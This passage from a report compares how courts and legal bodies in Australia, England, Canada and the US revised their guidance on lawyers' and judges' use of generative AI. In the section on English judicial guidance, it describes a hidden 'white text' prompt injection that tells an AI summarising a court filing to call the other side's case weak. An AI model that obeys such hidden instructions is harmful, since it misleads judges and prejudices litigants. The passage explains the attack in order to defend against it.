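| Witness evidence | AI may not generate the content | The same, but AI may do work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting |
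| Checking citations | Not with generative AI | Not "solely" with generative AI |
| Expert reports | Permission needed | Permission needed |

The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *AI Practice Note* (2025), a one-page notice, describes these as "some minor amendments". Most of them are, but the one in the first row replaced an absolute ban with three conditions, which closely follow the assurances Bell had asked for in December. The notice attributes the change to concerns that lawyers had raised in writing and at the briefing. AI had changed little in those ten weeks, but Bell had heard more about how firms were already using it.

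The new conditions depend heavily on the lawyer's own judgment. The court does not inspect the contract with the supplier, so a lawyer may have to rely on the supplier's assurances. Litigants who represent themselves gain much less, because few have access to a system on those terms. The rules became slightly stricter for programs that build chronologies. The note did not originally cover them, but anyone using one on restricted information now has to meet the same conditions.

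The exception for preparatory work is useful but hard to apply. If a solicitor records an interview with a witness, software may transcribe it and an AI program may summarise the transcript. But if the program then arranges the answers into numbered paragraphs, that could be preparation, or it could be rephrasing the evidence, which the note still forbids. The English working group's test raises the same difficulty, since a tool can influence what a statement contains just by putting some answers first.

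Bell's changes spread quickly through other courts. The District Court had adopted the note "as it may from time to time be amended", so the January text replaced the November one there without a new decision. Several other courts and tribunals in the state have adopted the note. Parts of it went into the state's civil procedure rules, which are harder to change than a practice note.

A federal court case, to which SC Gen 23 did not apply, soon showed why judges were worried. In *Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)*, a lawyer filed documents containing nonexistent citations produced by AI. The judge referred the lawyer to the state's legal services commissioner, according to Mondaq's *NSW Supreme Court's new rules for AI in legal practice*.

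Bell had promised periodic reviews because the technology was developing quickly. He opened the first on 17 November 2025, and *Use of Generative AI* (Bell, 2025) gave the profession a month to send submissions. He cited a year's worth of new literature on AI in the courts and named no particular fault in the note. On 9 June 2026, a list of Australian court rules in *Artificial Intelligence*, by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, still gave the note's status as "currently under review". By then the January 2025 text had been in force for 16 months. Its examples of generative AI include Google Bard, a name Google dropped nine months before Bell issued the first version, and it does not cover AI agents.

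Although the review was unfinished, the Local Court of New South Wales adopted the note from 12 January 2026, again with any later amendments, according to its *Practice Note* (2026).

### Other Australian courts choose permission with consequences

The neighbouring state of Victoria acted earlier and less strictly. Its Supreme Court published guidelines in 2024 that let lawyers and litigants use AI but reminded them of their existing duties. In May 2026 the court replaced advice with a practice note, SC Gen 25, after a review by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, a public body that advises on changes to the law. Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria* describes the new documents as building on the 2024 guidelines.

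The new note still permits AI, partly because it may help people who cannot afford a lawyer. Court users are responsible for what they file whether or not they used AI. Anyone who files an inaccurate document may have to pay costs, and lawyers who rely on unchecked output face further sanctions, as Carolino (2026) reported in *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*. Victoria therefore made its guidance firmer without adopting its neighbour's bans. (The court issued separate guidelines for judges at the same time.)

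The Federal Court of Australia published its practice note in April 2026, three years after the *Mata* filing. In its announcement, reproduced in *GenAI* (2026), the court mentions the potential benefits of generative AI, sets out duties of disclosure, and asks for particular caution with pleadings, submissions, evidence and confidential material. The federal family court followed with a practice direction for everyone who uses the court. *FCFCOA practice direction on AI use lists obligations for all court users* (Carolino, 2026) reports that lawyers should give certain experts a copy.

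The Supreme Court of Tasmania's guidelines came later, taking effect on 21 October 2026. *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) summarises them. Court users must verify everything in a document they prepared with generative AI. They do not have to certify that they used it, but they must say so if the court asks, and be ready to explain which tools they used and how they checked the output. Experts must disclose AI use under their existing code of conduct. A judge can give a non-compliant document less weight, ignore it, order costs or dismiss the case, and can refer a lawyer to the profession's disciplinary board.

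Singapore's courts had taken a similar approach to disclosure. They allow the use of AI and do not require a statement in advance, but may ask court users to declare that they followed the guidance.

In 2025, Queensland's Supreme Court issued a practice direction for lawyers titled *Accuracy of References in Submissions*. The title does not mention AI, and a wrong citation causes the same trouble whether a lawyer copies it from an old textbook or takes it from a chatbot. Several other Queensland courts have adopted the direction. People without lawyers have separate guidelines on generative AI.

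### American evidence rules stall

Besides false citations in lawyers' filings, American judges have had to consider evidence that a machine produces, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed from a video. An expert who testified to that speed would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge would ask whether the opinion rested on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and whether the expert had applied those methods reliably to the case. If a party offers only the program's output, there is no expert to question.

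In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707, under which a judge could admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert only if it met the Rule 702 tests for expert testimony. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. Public comment closed in February 2026.

By late 2026 the wider effort to write AI rules was in trouble. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* attributes this to worries about the burden on litigators, rulemaking that is slow compared with the technology, and disagreement about how to define AI. Law360 reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing the prominent project" despite vivid examples of the risks.

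Rule 707 illustrates each of these problems. A party that now submits a program's output as an ordinary exhibit might have to hire an expert to prove that the program is reliable, which could cost more than a small claim is worth. The drafters also had to distinguish "machine-generated" evidence from the output of simple instruments, although ordinary devices contain more and more software. If they defined the term broadly, the rule would cover routine records, but a narrow definition could miss the systems that most need scrutiny.

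The process was slow even without objections. A federal evidence rule passes through an advisory committee, a standing committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to intervene. Rule 707 could not have taken effect before December 2027, more than two years after publication. Bell could issue and amend practice notes on his own authority, and he rewrote his in under ten weeks. The American process gives opponents more chances to stop a bad rule, but it makes it risky to name particular technologies, because the text may be out of date before it applies.

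For now, American judges must apply the existing evidence rules to machine output case by case. Rule 11 and any orders from individual judges and districts still govern lawyers' use of chatbots.

### Which rules survived revision

Bans lasted when the reason for them did not depend on how good the tool was. Bell kept restricted information out of AI programs because he doubted that suppliers could contain it, and once lawyers persuaded him that some could, he had little reason to keep the ban absolute. He banned AI-written witness evidence because a court wants to hear what the witness remembers, in the witness's own words, and a more fluent model makes those words easier to lose. The January revision kept that ban with one clarification, and the English working group, which rejected most other restrictions, proposed a declaration with much the same purpose.

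General disclosure duties have fared worse when reconsidered. The American appeals court abandoned its certification proposal, the Civil Justice Council kept its objection to general disclosure after consulting on it, and Tasmania expressly decided against certification. Such duties survive in Texas and in the orders of judges such as Arteaga. The case for them is reasonable, since a judge who knows that a chatbot helped write a brief can check its citations more closely. But the warning loses its value when most briefs carry it, and a lawyer careless enough to cite unread cases may also be careless about disclosure.

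Narrower disclosure duties have lasted better, particularly for experts. The other side can check a citation without knowing who found it, but to test an expert's conclusion properly it needs to know how the expert reached it. New South Wales still requires experts to disclose the AI they used, and England is moving towards a similar requirement. Tasmania and Singapore require disclosure on request, which lets judges ask when something looks wrong.

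Almost all courts have kept the duty to check sources, and they have hardly needed to change it. It applies whether a lawyer uses a chatbot, a search engine or a textbook, so nobody has to define AI or update a list of products. Bell's only amendment was to add the word "solely", which lets a lawyer use AI as one of several checks.

The duty to check citations has survived revision, but that is not evidence that it works, since the lawyers in *Mata* and *Ayinde* were already bound by it. Courts appear to have revised their rules in response to objections from lawyers or reports from reform bodies, not measurements of whether an earlier version reduced false citations. Checking is also becoming more demanding, because the error may now be a real judgment cited for something it does not support. In New South Wales, a lawyer must confirm that each citation is real, accurate and relevant, which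 means somebody has to read the judgment.

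## Guidance for judges on their own use of AI

When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opposing side has good reason to look it up. Nobody is in that position when a judge relies on a chatbot's mistake, so the error may come to light only if the losing side studies the judgment and appeals. Ministers also cannot simply write rules for judges. The justice minister Sarah Sackman (2025) told Parliament in *Courts* that judges in England and Wales are constitutionally independent and set their own policies on AI. Senior judges there and in Canada have therefore advised their colleagues themselves.

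### Three English editions in two years

The first English guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023), came out on 12 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT launched. The judiciary called it a "first step" and promised to keep it under review as the technology developed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Guidance issued for judicial office holders on the use of AI* (2023). In a few pages, the judiciary told judges, tribunal members and their staff to understand the tools, keep information confidential, check accuracy, watch for bias, maintain security, take responsibility for their work, and remember that people appearing before them may have used AI too.

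The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has replaced this text twice under the same title, in April 2025 and October 2025. Most sentences are the same in all three editions.

| Passage | December 2023 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary | 6 terms | 13 terms, including "AI agent" and "hallucination" | 14 terms, with "white text" added |
| Secure tool for judges | None yet, but one "may become available" | Copilot Chat, with its own section | No section on Copilot Chat |
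| Tools to treat as public | All AI tools | All public AI tools | All public AI tools |
| Paid subscriptions | Judges who have one should use it | The same | No advice, but judges must make sure a tool is secure |
| Google's chatbot | Bard | Bard | Gemini |
| Reading the case papers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Judges "must always read the underlying documents" |
| Legal analysis by public chatbots | Not convincing | The same words | The same words |

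The April 2025 revision came 16 months after the original, and its most obvious trigger was a newly supplied tool. The next edition followed in little more than six months. The judiciary gave no reason for the October revision, but incidents probably played a part. It was the first edition since the *Ayinde* judgment on invented citations, and EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* set it beside several recent cases in which immigration lawyers had cited nonexistent judgments. (EIN, an immigration law service, reproduced a copy dated 31 October, the day of publication. The cover of the copy on the judiciary's website has the date 8 October.)

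The judiciary's announcement of the October edition, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), is a poor guide to what changed. It lists fuller advice on bias in training data, hallucinations and confidentiality, but only the advice on hallucinations grew. The section on bias is identical to April's, and the section on confidentiality differs only in the new name of Google's chatbot and a corrected typing error. The announcement omits the new rule on reading documents and the removal of the section on Copilot Chat. As with the British government's Playbook, readers have to compare the two texts to find the most important changes.

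### Copilot Chat and confidential information

In 2023 the judiciary told judges to treat anything they typed into a public chatbot as "being published to all the world". It added that tools designed for the courts might become available, and that "until that happens" judges should assume any AI tool could make their entries public.

The condition was met in April 2025, when judges gained access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their work devices. Data that judges enter while signed in with a judicial account stays within the privacy and security protections of Microsoft 365. The main change to the general rule was the addition of "public", so judges should now treat all public AI tools as capable of disclosing what they enter.

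The rest of the text was less carefully adjusted. The judiciary stated that all its guidance applied to Copilot Chat, and the guidance included the sentence "Do not enter information which is private or confidential". That sentence follows one about public chatbots and probably refers only to them, but a cautious judge could read it as a ban on entering confidential papers into Copilot Chat, which the judiciary had supplied to protect such papers.

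In October 2025 the judiciary removed the section on Copilot Chat, so the guidance no longer named any tool that was safe for confidential work. But three weeks later Sackman confirmed that judges had secure versions of Copilot and that the deployment had gone through a data protection impact assessment. The judiciary also replaced its advice to use paid subscriptions, which it had described as generally more secure than free ones, with a short instruction to make sure a tool is secure before using it. Judges may find this harder to follow, because few of them can assess a supplier's security.

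Another passage on confidentiality has stayed in the guidance since 2023 although it describes the technology inaccurately. According to all three editions, public chatbots remember every question and can use the information to answer other users. Like Chief Justice Bell's worry about private legal systems in New South Wales, this is exaggerated, because a question normally reaches other users only if the company trains a later model on it. The confidentiality rule is still sensible, because a judge cannot see what a company does with its records.

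The judiciary had always advised judges to turn off a chatbot's history where they could. In April 2025 it explained that doing so should keep their data out of training and lead to the deletion of conversations after 30 days, but that judges should still assume that anything they enter is disclosed.

### Agents and hidden instructions

The glossary more than doubled in April 2025. One of the new terms was "AI agent", which the judiciary defined as software that perceives its surroundings through AI and acts on what it learns in pursuit of a goal. The British government published its papers on agents eight days later. Neither 2025 edition of the guidance uses the term outside the glossary or advises judges on whether to use an agent, what it may have access to, or how to stop it.

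In October 2025 the guidance added a definition of "white text" and a warning about it. White text is text that a human reader cannot see, typically because it is white on a white background, but that a computer can still read. For example, a party could add a line in white letters at the foot of a written argument, instructing any AI system to describe the other side's case as weak. The line would look like blank space on the judge's screen. If the judge asks a chatbot for a summary, the software extracts the words regardless of their colour and passes them to the language model with the rest of the document. The model may then follow the line as if the judge had written it.

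Copilot Chat's privacy protections keep information from getting out, so they do not protect against a hidden line in a document the judge puts in. The judiciary responded by stressing that judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. Its new rule that judges must read the underlying documents is a more useful safeguard, because a judge who reads the argument will probably notice if the summary does not match the visible text, even though they will not see the hidden line.

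The judiciary also extended its list of signs that a party has used AI. Since 2023 the list had included unfamiliar case names, American spelling, and writing that seems persuasive but contains obvious errors on closer inspection. In October 2025 it added leftover fragments of a chatbot conversation, such as a refusal. A careful litigant with a good model may show none of these signs, because they all depend on carelessness or on weaknesses in the software.

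### What the guidance says AI cannot do

The October 2025 edition lists a few tasks for which the judiciary does not recommend AI. It says of legal analysis that "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". The December 2023 and April 2025 editions contain the same sentence, word for word.

The repetition is odd because the sentence describes "current" chatbots, which in 2023 meant the chatbots of that year. By October 2025 several companies were selling reasoning models, so the same sentence made a claim about quite different products, whether or not it was still true. None of the editions cites any evidence for the claim. It also covers only public chatbots, and the judiciary gave no view on the reasoning of Copilot Chat, a private tool that uses the same kind of language model.

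Several other limitations have stayed the same since 2023:

- Public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases.
- They produce the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer.
- They are a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify, though they can be a useful reminder of something the judge would recognise as correct.
- Their view of the law often leans heavily on American law.

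The first of these fits a basic chatbot better than one that searches the web. In October 2025, though, the judiciary adjusted its warnings in a way that suits chatbots that search. It warned that cited source material might itself be a hallucination, and told judges to check the final results of any research against "maintained authoritative legal sources". It also said that wrong answers "are not infrequent". It had already named American law as a likely influence on the answers, and it now added outdated law.

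The list of useful tasks grew even as the warnings about accuracy became firmer. In 2023 the judiciary suggested using AI to summarise long texts, find topics for presentations, and write emails and memoranda. In April 2025 it added sorting emails by priority, and transcribing and summarising meetings. These are office tasks, which the judiciary has kept separate from deciding cases throughout.

### The Master of the Rolls speaks up for AI

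Sir Geoffrey Vos, who led the civil courts of England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, was one of the four senior judges whose names appeared under the October 2025 announcement. EIN reported that in a speech that month he compared AI to a chain saw or a helicopter, very useful in the right hands but "super-dangerous" in the wrong ones.

By the following summer, Vos was putting much more weight on AI's usefulness. On 18 August 2026 he lectured at the Supreme Court of New South Wales, whose chief justice, Andrew Bell, has called his own approach to AI "relatively conservative". In the lecture, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2026), he argued that lawyers and judges have no choice but to embrace AI. He said he used language models daily and found their quality "generally remarkable". His colleagues had found that many AI-written arguments from people without lawyers were better than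 what such litigants used to produce.

Vos also rejected the argument that hallucinations are a reason to avoid AI, calling it "entirely flawed". In Vos's view, a lawyer who puts their name to false material deserves to be punished for failing to check it, whether the error came from a trainee or a language model. Vos thought critics held AI to a stricter standard than people, who also make mistakes and have biases.

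None of this contradicts the guidance outright. Vos quoted its rules on checking and confidentiality with approval. He was talking about using AI to find things out and always confirming the results, not about letting it reason through a case. But the emphasis is very different. The guidance calls AI a poor way to do legal research, whereas Vos included "basic legal research" among the things it does well, because it gives lawyers a head start. The two positions are closest when the judge knows the area of law well enough to recognise a wrong answer.

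Vos was more cautious about decisions. In April 2026 he had told Scottish judges that economic pressure would inevitably lead machines to inform or direct routine judgments, perhaps beginning with the calculation of personal injury damages. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he added that people should give up a human decision only with their fully informed consent, and only after Parliament had carefully debated the matter and changed the law. In Sydney he argued that an AI system can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" before which the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing, though he acknowledged that others disagree.

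Vos thought the hardest part of the problem was distinguishing a decision that a machine makes from one that it only assists. Research programs such as Harvey and Legora can find the relevant cases for a judge, but they can also answer the question the judge has to decide, and much faster than the judge can check the answer. Vos thought it possible, "even perhaps likely", that some judges would be tempted to use language models outside the guidance.

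### The position statement of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary responded to these developments with a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* rather than a fourth edition of its guidance. The statement came from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, who was due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls the following month. The judiciary said the statement complemented its guidance and did not overlap with it, so the October 2025 text stayed in force, including the sentence on analysis and reasoning.

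The guidance advises individual judges and their staff, while the statement is for the senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on introducing AI. The statement covers training, trials, governance and what to tell the public, and its general approach is "cautious but positive".

According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement bars AI from deciding the outcome of a case or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. The judiciary has been trying out AI on lower-risk tasks: summaries, transcripts, redaction, plain-language versions, chronologies, document analysis and administration. The trials also tested how reliable the output was and how much human checking it needed. A steering group led by the lead AI judge must now assess the legal, ethical, security and other risks of any new product or use before it goes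 ahead.

Some of these tasks are closer to judging than others. Redacting names from a judgment doesn't affect the result, but a chronology can, because a judge who relies on one that omits a meeting may never ask what happened there. The ban on letting AI replace a judge's assessment of evidence therefore depends on someone checking the chronology against the documents, which is slow in a case with thousands of pages.

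The statement limits judges to approved tools, which must store data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have web access switched off, as Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance, which still explains how to use public chatbots safely, including how to turn off the chat history in ChatGPT and Gemini. If the rule covers all judicial work, most of that advice is redundant. Switching off web access reduces the risk of leaks and keeps out misleading pages, but it also means the approved tools cannot look up a judgment given last week.

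### Canada's two editions

The Canadian Judicial Council, a body of the country's chief justices, published the first edition of its *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, prepared by Felsky and Eltis (2024), in September 2024. The guidelines begin by prohibiting judges from delegating a decision to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". Judges may still ask a clerk about the law, have an assistant proofread a draft, or use a spelling checker and dictation software.

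Those four words make the Canadian rule less dependent on the state of the technology than the English remark about unconvincing chatbots. That remark is a factual claim about chatbots, so it will need revising if they come to reason convincingly, and a judge might then fairly wonder whether the objection to using them for legal analysis still holds. Felsky and Eltis based their rule on who holds the power to judge, so it would apply equally to a program that reasoned better than any judge.

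The 2024 edition's stated purpose was to raise awareness of the risks and prevent delegation, while encouraging safe and appropriate uses. Most of its seven guidelines are about institutions, and they address questions that the English guidance hardly touches, such as independence from suppliers and governments and the legality of training data. For example, to reduce a backlog, a ministry might introduce an AI service for settling disputes that gradually draws cases away from independent courts. A court could also find itself relying on a product built from copyrighted or private material taken without permission.

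The fifth guideline requires any AI tool used in court applications to give understandable explanations for its output, much as judges must give reasons. This is hard for a language model to do reliably. It can always write a fluent explanation when asked, but the explanation may not describe how it arrived at the answer. A court that accepts the explanation at face value meets the wording of the guideline but learns little about how the model produced its output.

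Felsky and Eltis also recommended pilot projects, a formal assessment before any court introduced AI, and further assessments afterwards to keep pace with the tools. Two years later, England's steering group now does something similar. Felsky and Eltis also used more current examples, naming Gemini in September 2024, while the English judiciary still named Bard in April 2025.

The 2024 guidelines were expected to need continuous updating. The second edition, published 25 months later in October 2026, puts its emphasis on encouraging judges to use AI within limits. The 2024 text already contained some encouragement and the new one keeps firm limits, so the change is one of degree. The more practical addition is an appendix that classifies tasks as appropriate, high-risk or inappropriate.

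England's guidance has had only two lists since 2023, one of useful tasks and one of tasks the judiciary does not recommend. The Canadian scheme has a category between them for work that is neither routine nor ruled out. A judge with a particular task in mind can use a list like this more easily than a principle such as "exercise caution". But a list will need revising more often, because the risk of a task depends partly on how well the tools perform it, while the ban on delegating decisions does not depend on their performance.

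### Quebec restricts use

In September 2026, a month before the council's second edition, Quebec's courts took the opposite approach and issued guidelines that restrict judges' use of AI. The courts and the council made different choices about how much risk to accept. Differences in the technology cannot explain the contrast, because judges in Montreal and Toronto could buy the same products that autumn.

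### Judges answer for what bears their name

Under all these documents, judges decide cases themselves and are responsible for whatever appears under their names. The English guidance's sentence on personal responsibility is the same in 2023 and in both 2025 editions, and the 2026 position statement requires judges to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Canada's council has kept the principle in both editions, and Quebec's courts keep it alongside their restrictions.

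The rule that judges are responsible for their decisions needs no revision when AI improves, because it has always applied to work they delegate to clerks and assistants. But a judge can usually check a clerk's work in the time available, whereas AI can produce far more than a judge has time to check. Vos gave the example of a judge presented with 1,000 machine-made recommendations, who would inevitably end up approving them under pressure of time and money. Felsky and Eltis conceded in a footnote that human verification "may not be achievable" as models evolve. In either case, the judge would still be responsible for decisions that nobody had properly examined.

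The English rule that judges must read the underlying documents is the most concrete protection against this, but it means a summary saves much less time. A summary can still help a judge find a passage again or plan a hearing. Judges with heavy caseloads will be tempted to skip the reading.

In all three editions of its AI guidance, the English judiciary has told judges that they are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. So unless the AI has left an obvious mistake in the text, the parties cannot tell whether the judge read the documents or only an AI summary.

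## Guidance from legal, medical, education and research bodies

Lawyers, like judges, are responsible for whatever goes out under their names, a rule their professional bodies set long before chatbots existed. When an ethics committee writes about AI, it mostly explains how existing duties, such as keeping clients' information confidential and charging reasonable fees, apply to a new tool. When it revises that guidance, it tends to change the explanation but not the duties. Bodies that advise hospitals, schools and researchers have fewer settled duties to interpret, and they revise their guidance differently.

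### An American opinion written to last

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that almost every state has adopted in some form. In July 2024 its ethics committee applied them to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512.

The committee decided that competence requires lawyers to reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do, but not to become experts in AI. How much of the tool's work they have to check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants AI to summarise several hundred contracts may not have to read them all if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts themselves and found them accurate. Lawyers can therefore check less as tools improve, without anyone amending the opinion. But a test covers only the version the lawyer tried, and suppliers change their models often.

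The committee was stricter about confidentiality. A lawyer must explain the risk and get the client's informed consent before entering client information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. This rule depends on how a tool handles data rather than the quality of its writing.

As supervisors, senior lawyers must set clear policies on AI and train their staff. They should also vet AI suppliers much as they would an outside firm that handles documents for them.

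The advice on fees was the most contentious. A lawyer who bills by the hour and uses AI to draft a document in 15 minutes may charge for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours saved. The committee added that a lawyer who charges a flat fee may also have to lower it if AI makes the work much faster. *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice*, published in the online legal research journal LLRX, welcomed the committee's acceptance of AI but argued that the opinion "misfires on the issue of attorney fees". One reasonable objection to the flat-fee advice is that lawyers take the loss when a flat-fee job runs long, so it seems unfair to deny them the gain when it runs short. The committee based its position on the rule that fees must be reasonable, which counts the labour a job requires as one factor.

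The ABA usually supplements an opinion by issuing another one. The Law for Lawyers Today (2026) reported that by January 2026 its committee had reached Formal Opinion 520, on what lawyers owe to former clients, and the New York City Bar had issued an opinion on tools that record, transcribe and summarise calls. Opinion 512 was still in use that year. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules*, a formal opinion, relies on it and tells lawyers that AI "does not create new ethical duties". This way, no official text disappears without notice, but lawyers have to find the later opinions themselves.

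### California replaces its guidance

The State Bar of California, which licenses and disciplines lawyers there, published practical guidance on generative AI in November 2023, eight months before the ABA, and replaced the whole document in May 2026. A letter from the state's Supreme Court, dated 22 August 2025, prompted the revision. It directed the State Bar to consider moving its advice into the official comments on the conduct rules, and to consider what lawyers needed to know about AI agents. The working group that responded watched live demonstrations of agents, according to *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), a staff report that sets the old and new texts side by side.

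| Subject | November 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First duty discussed | Confidentiality | Competence |
| Clients' confidential information | Lawyers must keep it out of tools without adequate protection, and must anonymise it | Lawyers must keep it out of tools that may pose a material risk, unless the client gives informed consent |
| Telling clients about AI use | Lawyers "should" consider it | Lawyers "must" consider it |
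| Hourly fees | No charge for time that AI saved | Bills must reflect the time actually spent |
| Cost of the tools | Lawyers may pass it on as the law allows | General subscriptions are overhead; lawyers may pass on costs specific to one client, without a markup unless the client agrees in writing |
| AI agents | Not covered | Limits on their access, and no filing without a lawyer's approval |

The section on agents is the largest addition. An agent connected to a firm's email and document store can carry information from one client's case into another, so lawyers must limit its access and monitor it. They must not let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. An agent must not file documents or communicate with a court on its own.

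These limits rest on a general principle in the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that lawyers must oversee a system more closely as they give it more autonomy. The principle should apply to agents that nobody has built yet. It is less helpful to a lawyer deciding how closely to watch an agent that sorts new clients' enquiries overnight, because the State Bar did not define levels of autonomy or match controls to them. It did tell lawyers to reassess their tools periodically, which partly addresses the weakness in the ABA's advice on testing.

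The State Bar also tried to write a definition that would not become outdated. "Generative artificial intelligence" now includes "any current or future computational system" that generates outputs, recommendations or actions. The drafters avoided having to update a list of products, but the definition is less precise and, read literally, covers a spreadsheet.

The changes to the conduct rules are taking longer. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add new comments to six rules without changing the wording of the rules themselves. The bar revised three of the proposals after a first consultation and closed a second on 6 August 2026. Under one proposed comment, a lawyer could "reveal" a client's confidential information by exposing it to an AI system where there is a substantial risk of misuse,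 even if no person ever reads it. The risk would depend partly on whether the supplier keeps the data or trains on it.

Meanwhile, both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed Senate Bill 574, which writes guidance from the Judicial Council, the state courts' policy-making body, into statute, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk*. According to Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?*, the bill bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to AI or putting confidential information into public AI systems. It also requires them to take reasonable steps to verify what AI produces and to disclose AI use in court filings. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that he had signed a ban on lawyers "fully handing over core legal work" to AI (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework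 just got stronger*, 2026).

California's advice to lawyers therefore became legislation in under three years. The bill includes a general duty to disclose AI use, which is the duty courts elsewhere have most often dropped or rejected. Its effect will depend heavily on the word "fully", because few lawyers will admit they contributed nothing to a brief.

### England's barristers get two sets of advice

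The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, published *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* in January 2024 and revised it in November 2025. Its announcement, *Updated guidance on generative AI for the Bar*, attributes the revision to recent High Court judgments and the pace of change in the technology. *Bar Council's updated AI guidance*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the new version as an evolution of the first.

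Much of the new material is about incidents. The Bar Council discussed the invented citations in *Ayinde* at length, reminded barristers that their Inns of Court have law libraries, and warned about AI-assisted fraud. It also extended its advice to products made for lawyers, such as Lexis+ AI. Barristers who use them are just as responsible for the result as those who use ChatGPT. In support, it cited a Stanford University study in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of queries. The study dates from May 2024, so its figures describe the products as they were 18 months before the guidance.

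The Bar Council corrected its advice on confidentiality. The 2024 edition stated that ChatGPT and other models "use the inputs" from users to develop the system. The Bar Council changed this to "may use" and told barristers to learn about the protective settings. The guidance for English judges still contains a similar overstatement.

The Bar Council hardly changed its description of the technology. In both editions it stated that a language model "does not think for itself" and does not analyse the content of data, and that these models are too new for anyone to know which legal tasks suit them. The last claim was fair in January 2024, but it fits poorly with the later edition's list of products that firms were already paying for to do legal research and review documents. Reasoning models appear only in a passing remark that ChatGPT may show the word "thinking" while a user waits, which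 the Bar Council gave as an example of misleadingly human language. Neither edition covers agents.

A barrister who followed the 2025 advice would still have been fairly safe, because its instruction to verify everything applies even if its description of how the models work is wrong. Errors in that description matter more to barristers deciding whether a tool is worth using.

The Bar Council's text is not official guidance under the handbook of the profession's regulator, the Bar Standards Board. The regulator issued its own guidance on 18 May 2026, eleven months after the High Court ruled in *Ayinde* that guidance alone was insufficient. The Bar Standards Board (2026) gave that judgment, other cases of misuse and the growing use of AI as reasons for the guidance. Like the American committees, it applied existing duties to the new tools. Legal Cheek's *Hands off ChatGPT* (2026) reports that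 free tools such as ChatGPT will generally be unsuitable for legal work. It also cites a tribunal decision that uploading confidential documents to such a tool places them in the public domain and waives legal privilege.

The regulator also covered AI agents, which the Bar Council had left out six months earlier. *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* (Taddia, 2026) reports that the regulator classed agents as high-risk and told barristers to approach them with "absolute caution". California's conditions on access and approval are more useful to a barrister who has decided to try an agent.

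The Bar Standards Board (BSB) expects even barristers who avoid AI to have a basic awareness of the technology, and wants them to recognise that clients, solicitors and opponents may be using it. Spencer West's *The BSB's new AI guidance* (2026) presents this as part of the ordinary duty of competence. Extending the duty this way is sensible, since a solicitor can still send an AI-invented case to a barrister who has never used a chatbot.

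In October 2026 the Law Society, which represents solicitors, advised that firms may sometimes need a client's consent to use AI. It also said that firms that charge by time should bill only for the time they spend (Rose, 2026, *Law Society*). The ABA had taken much the same position on fees two years earlier.

### Duties that did not depend on the tools

All of these bodies kept three duties regardless of what the software could do. Lawyers are responsible for their work, they must not mislead a court, and those who bill by the hour may charge only for hours they worked. All three would still apply if legal research tools were perfect, and the duty on fees would matter more because lawyers would save more time on each job.

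The duty of confidentiality also remained, but its application changed. California dropped its requirement to anonymise client information, and both California and the Bar Council now ask lawyers to find out what each supplier does with data. These changes were made because suppliers had begun to offer different terms and settings, which a uniform warning no longer described, and not because the models had become better at writing or reasoning.

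Every body kept the duty to check AI output, but the ABA let the amount of checking vary with the tool, while the Bar Council requires barristers to verify every source. The ABA's approach will probably hold up better over time for large document reviews, where reading everything defeats the purpose of using AI. The stricter rule suits citations in court documents, because checking them takes little effort and one invented case can end a career.

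### Medicine

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models in January 2024. These models accept more than one kind of input, such as a written question and an X-ray, and can produce more than one kind of output. The WHO made more than 40 recommendations to governments, developers and health services.

Much of this guidance asks governments to create duties, whereas a bar association would interpret existing ones. The WHO wanted each government to have an agency assess and approve models for health care, as far as its resources allowed. It also wanted independent auditors to examine models after large-scale release and publish the results by patient group, such as by age or disability. These proposals concern institutions, so a new model does not make them obsolete.

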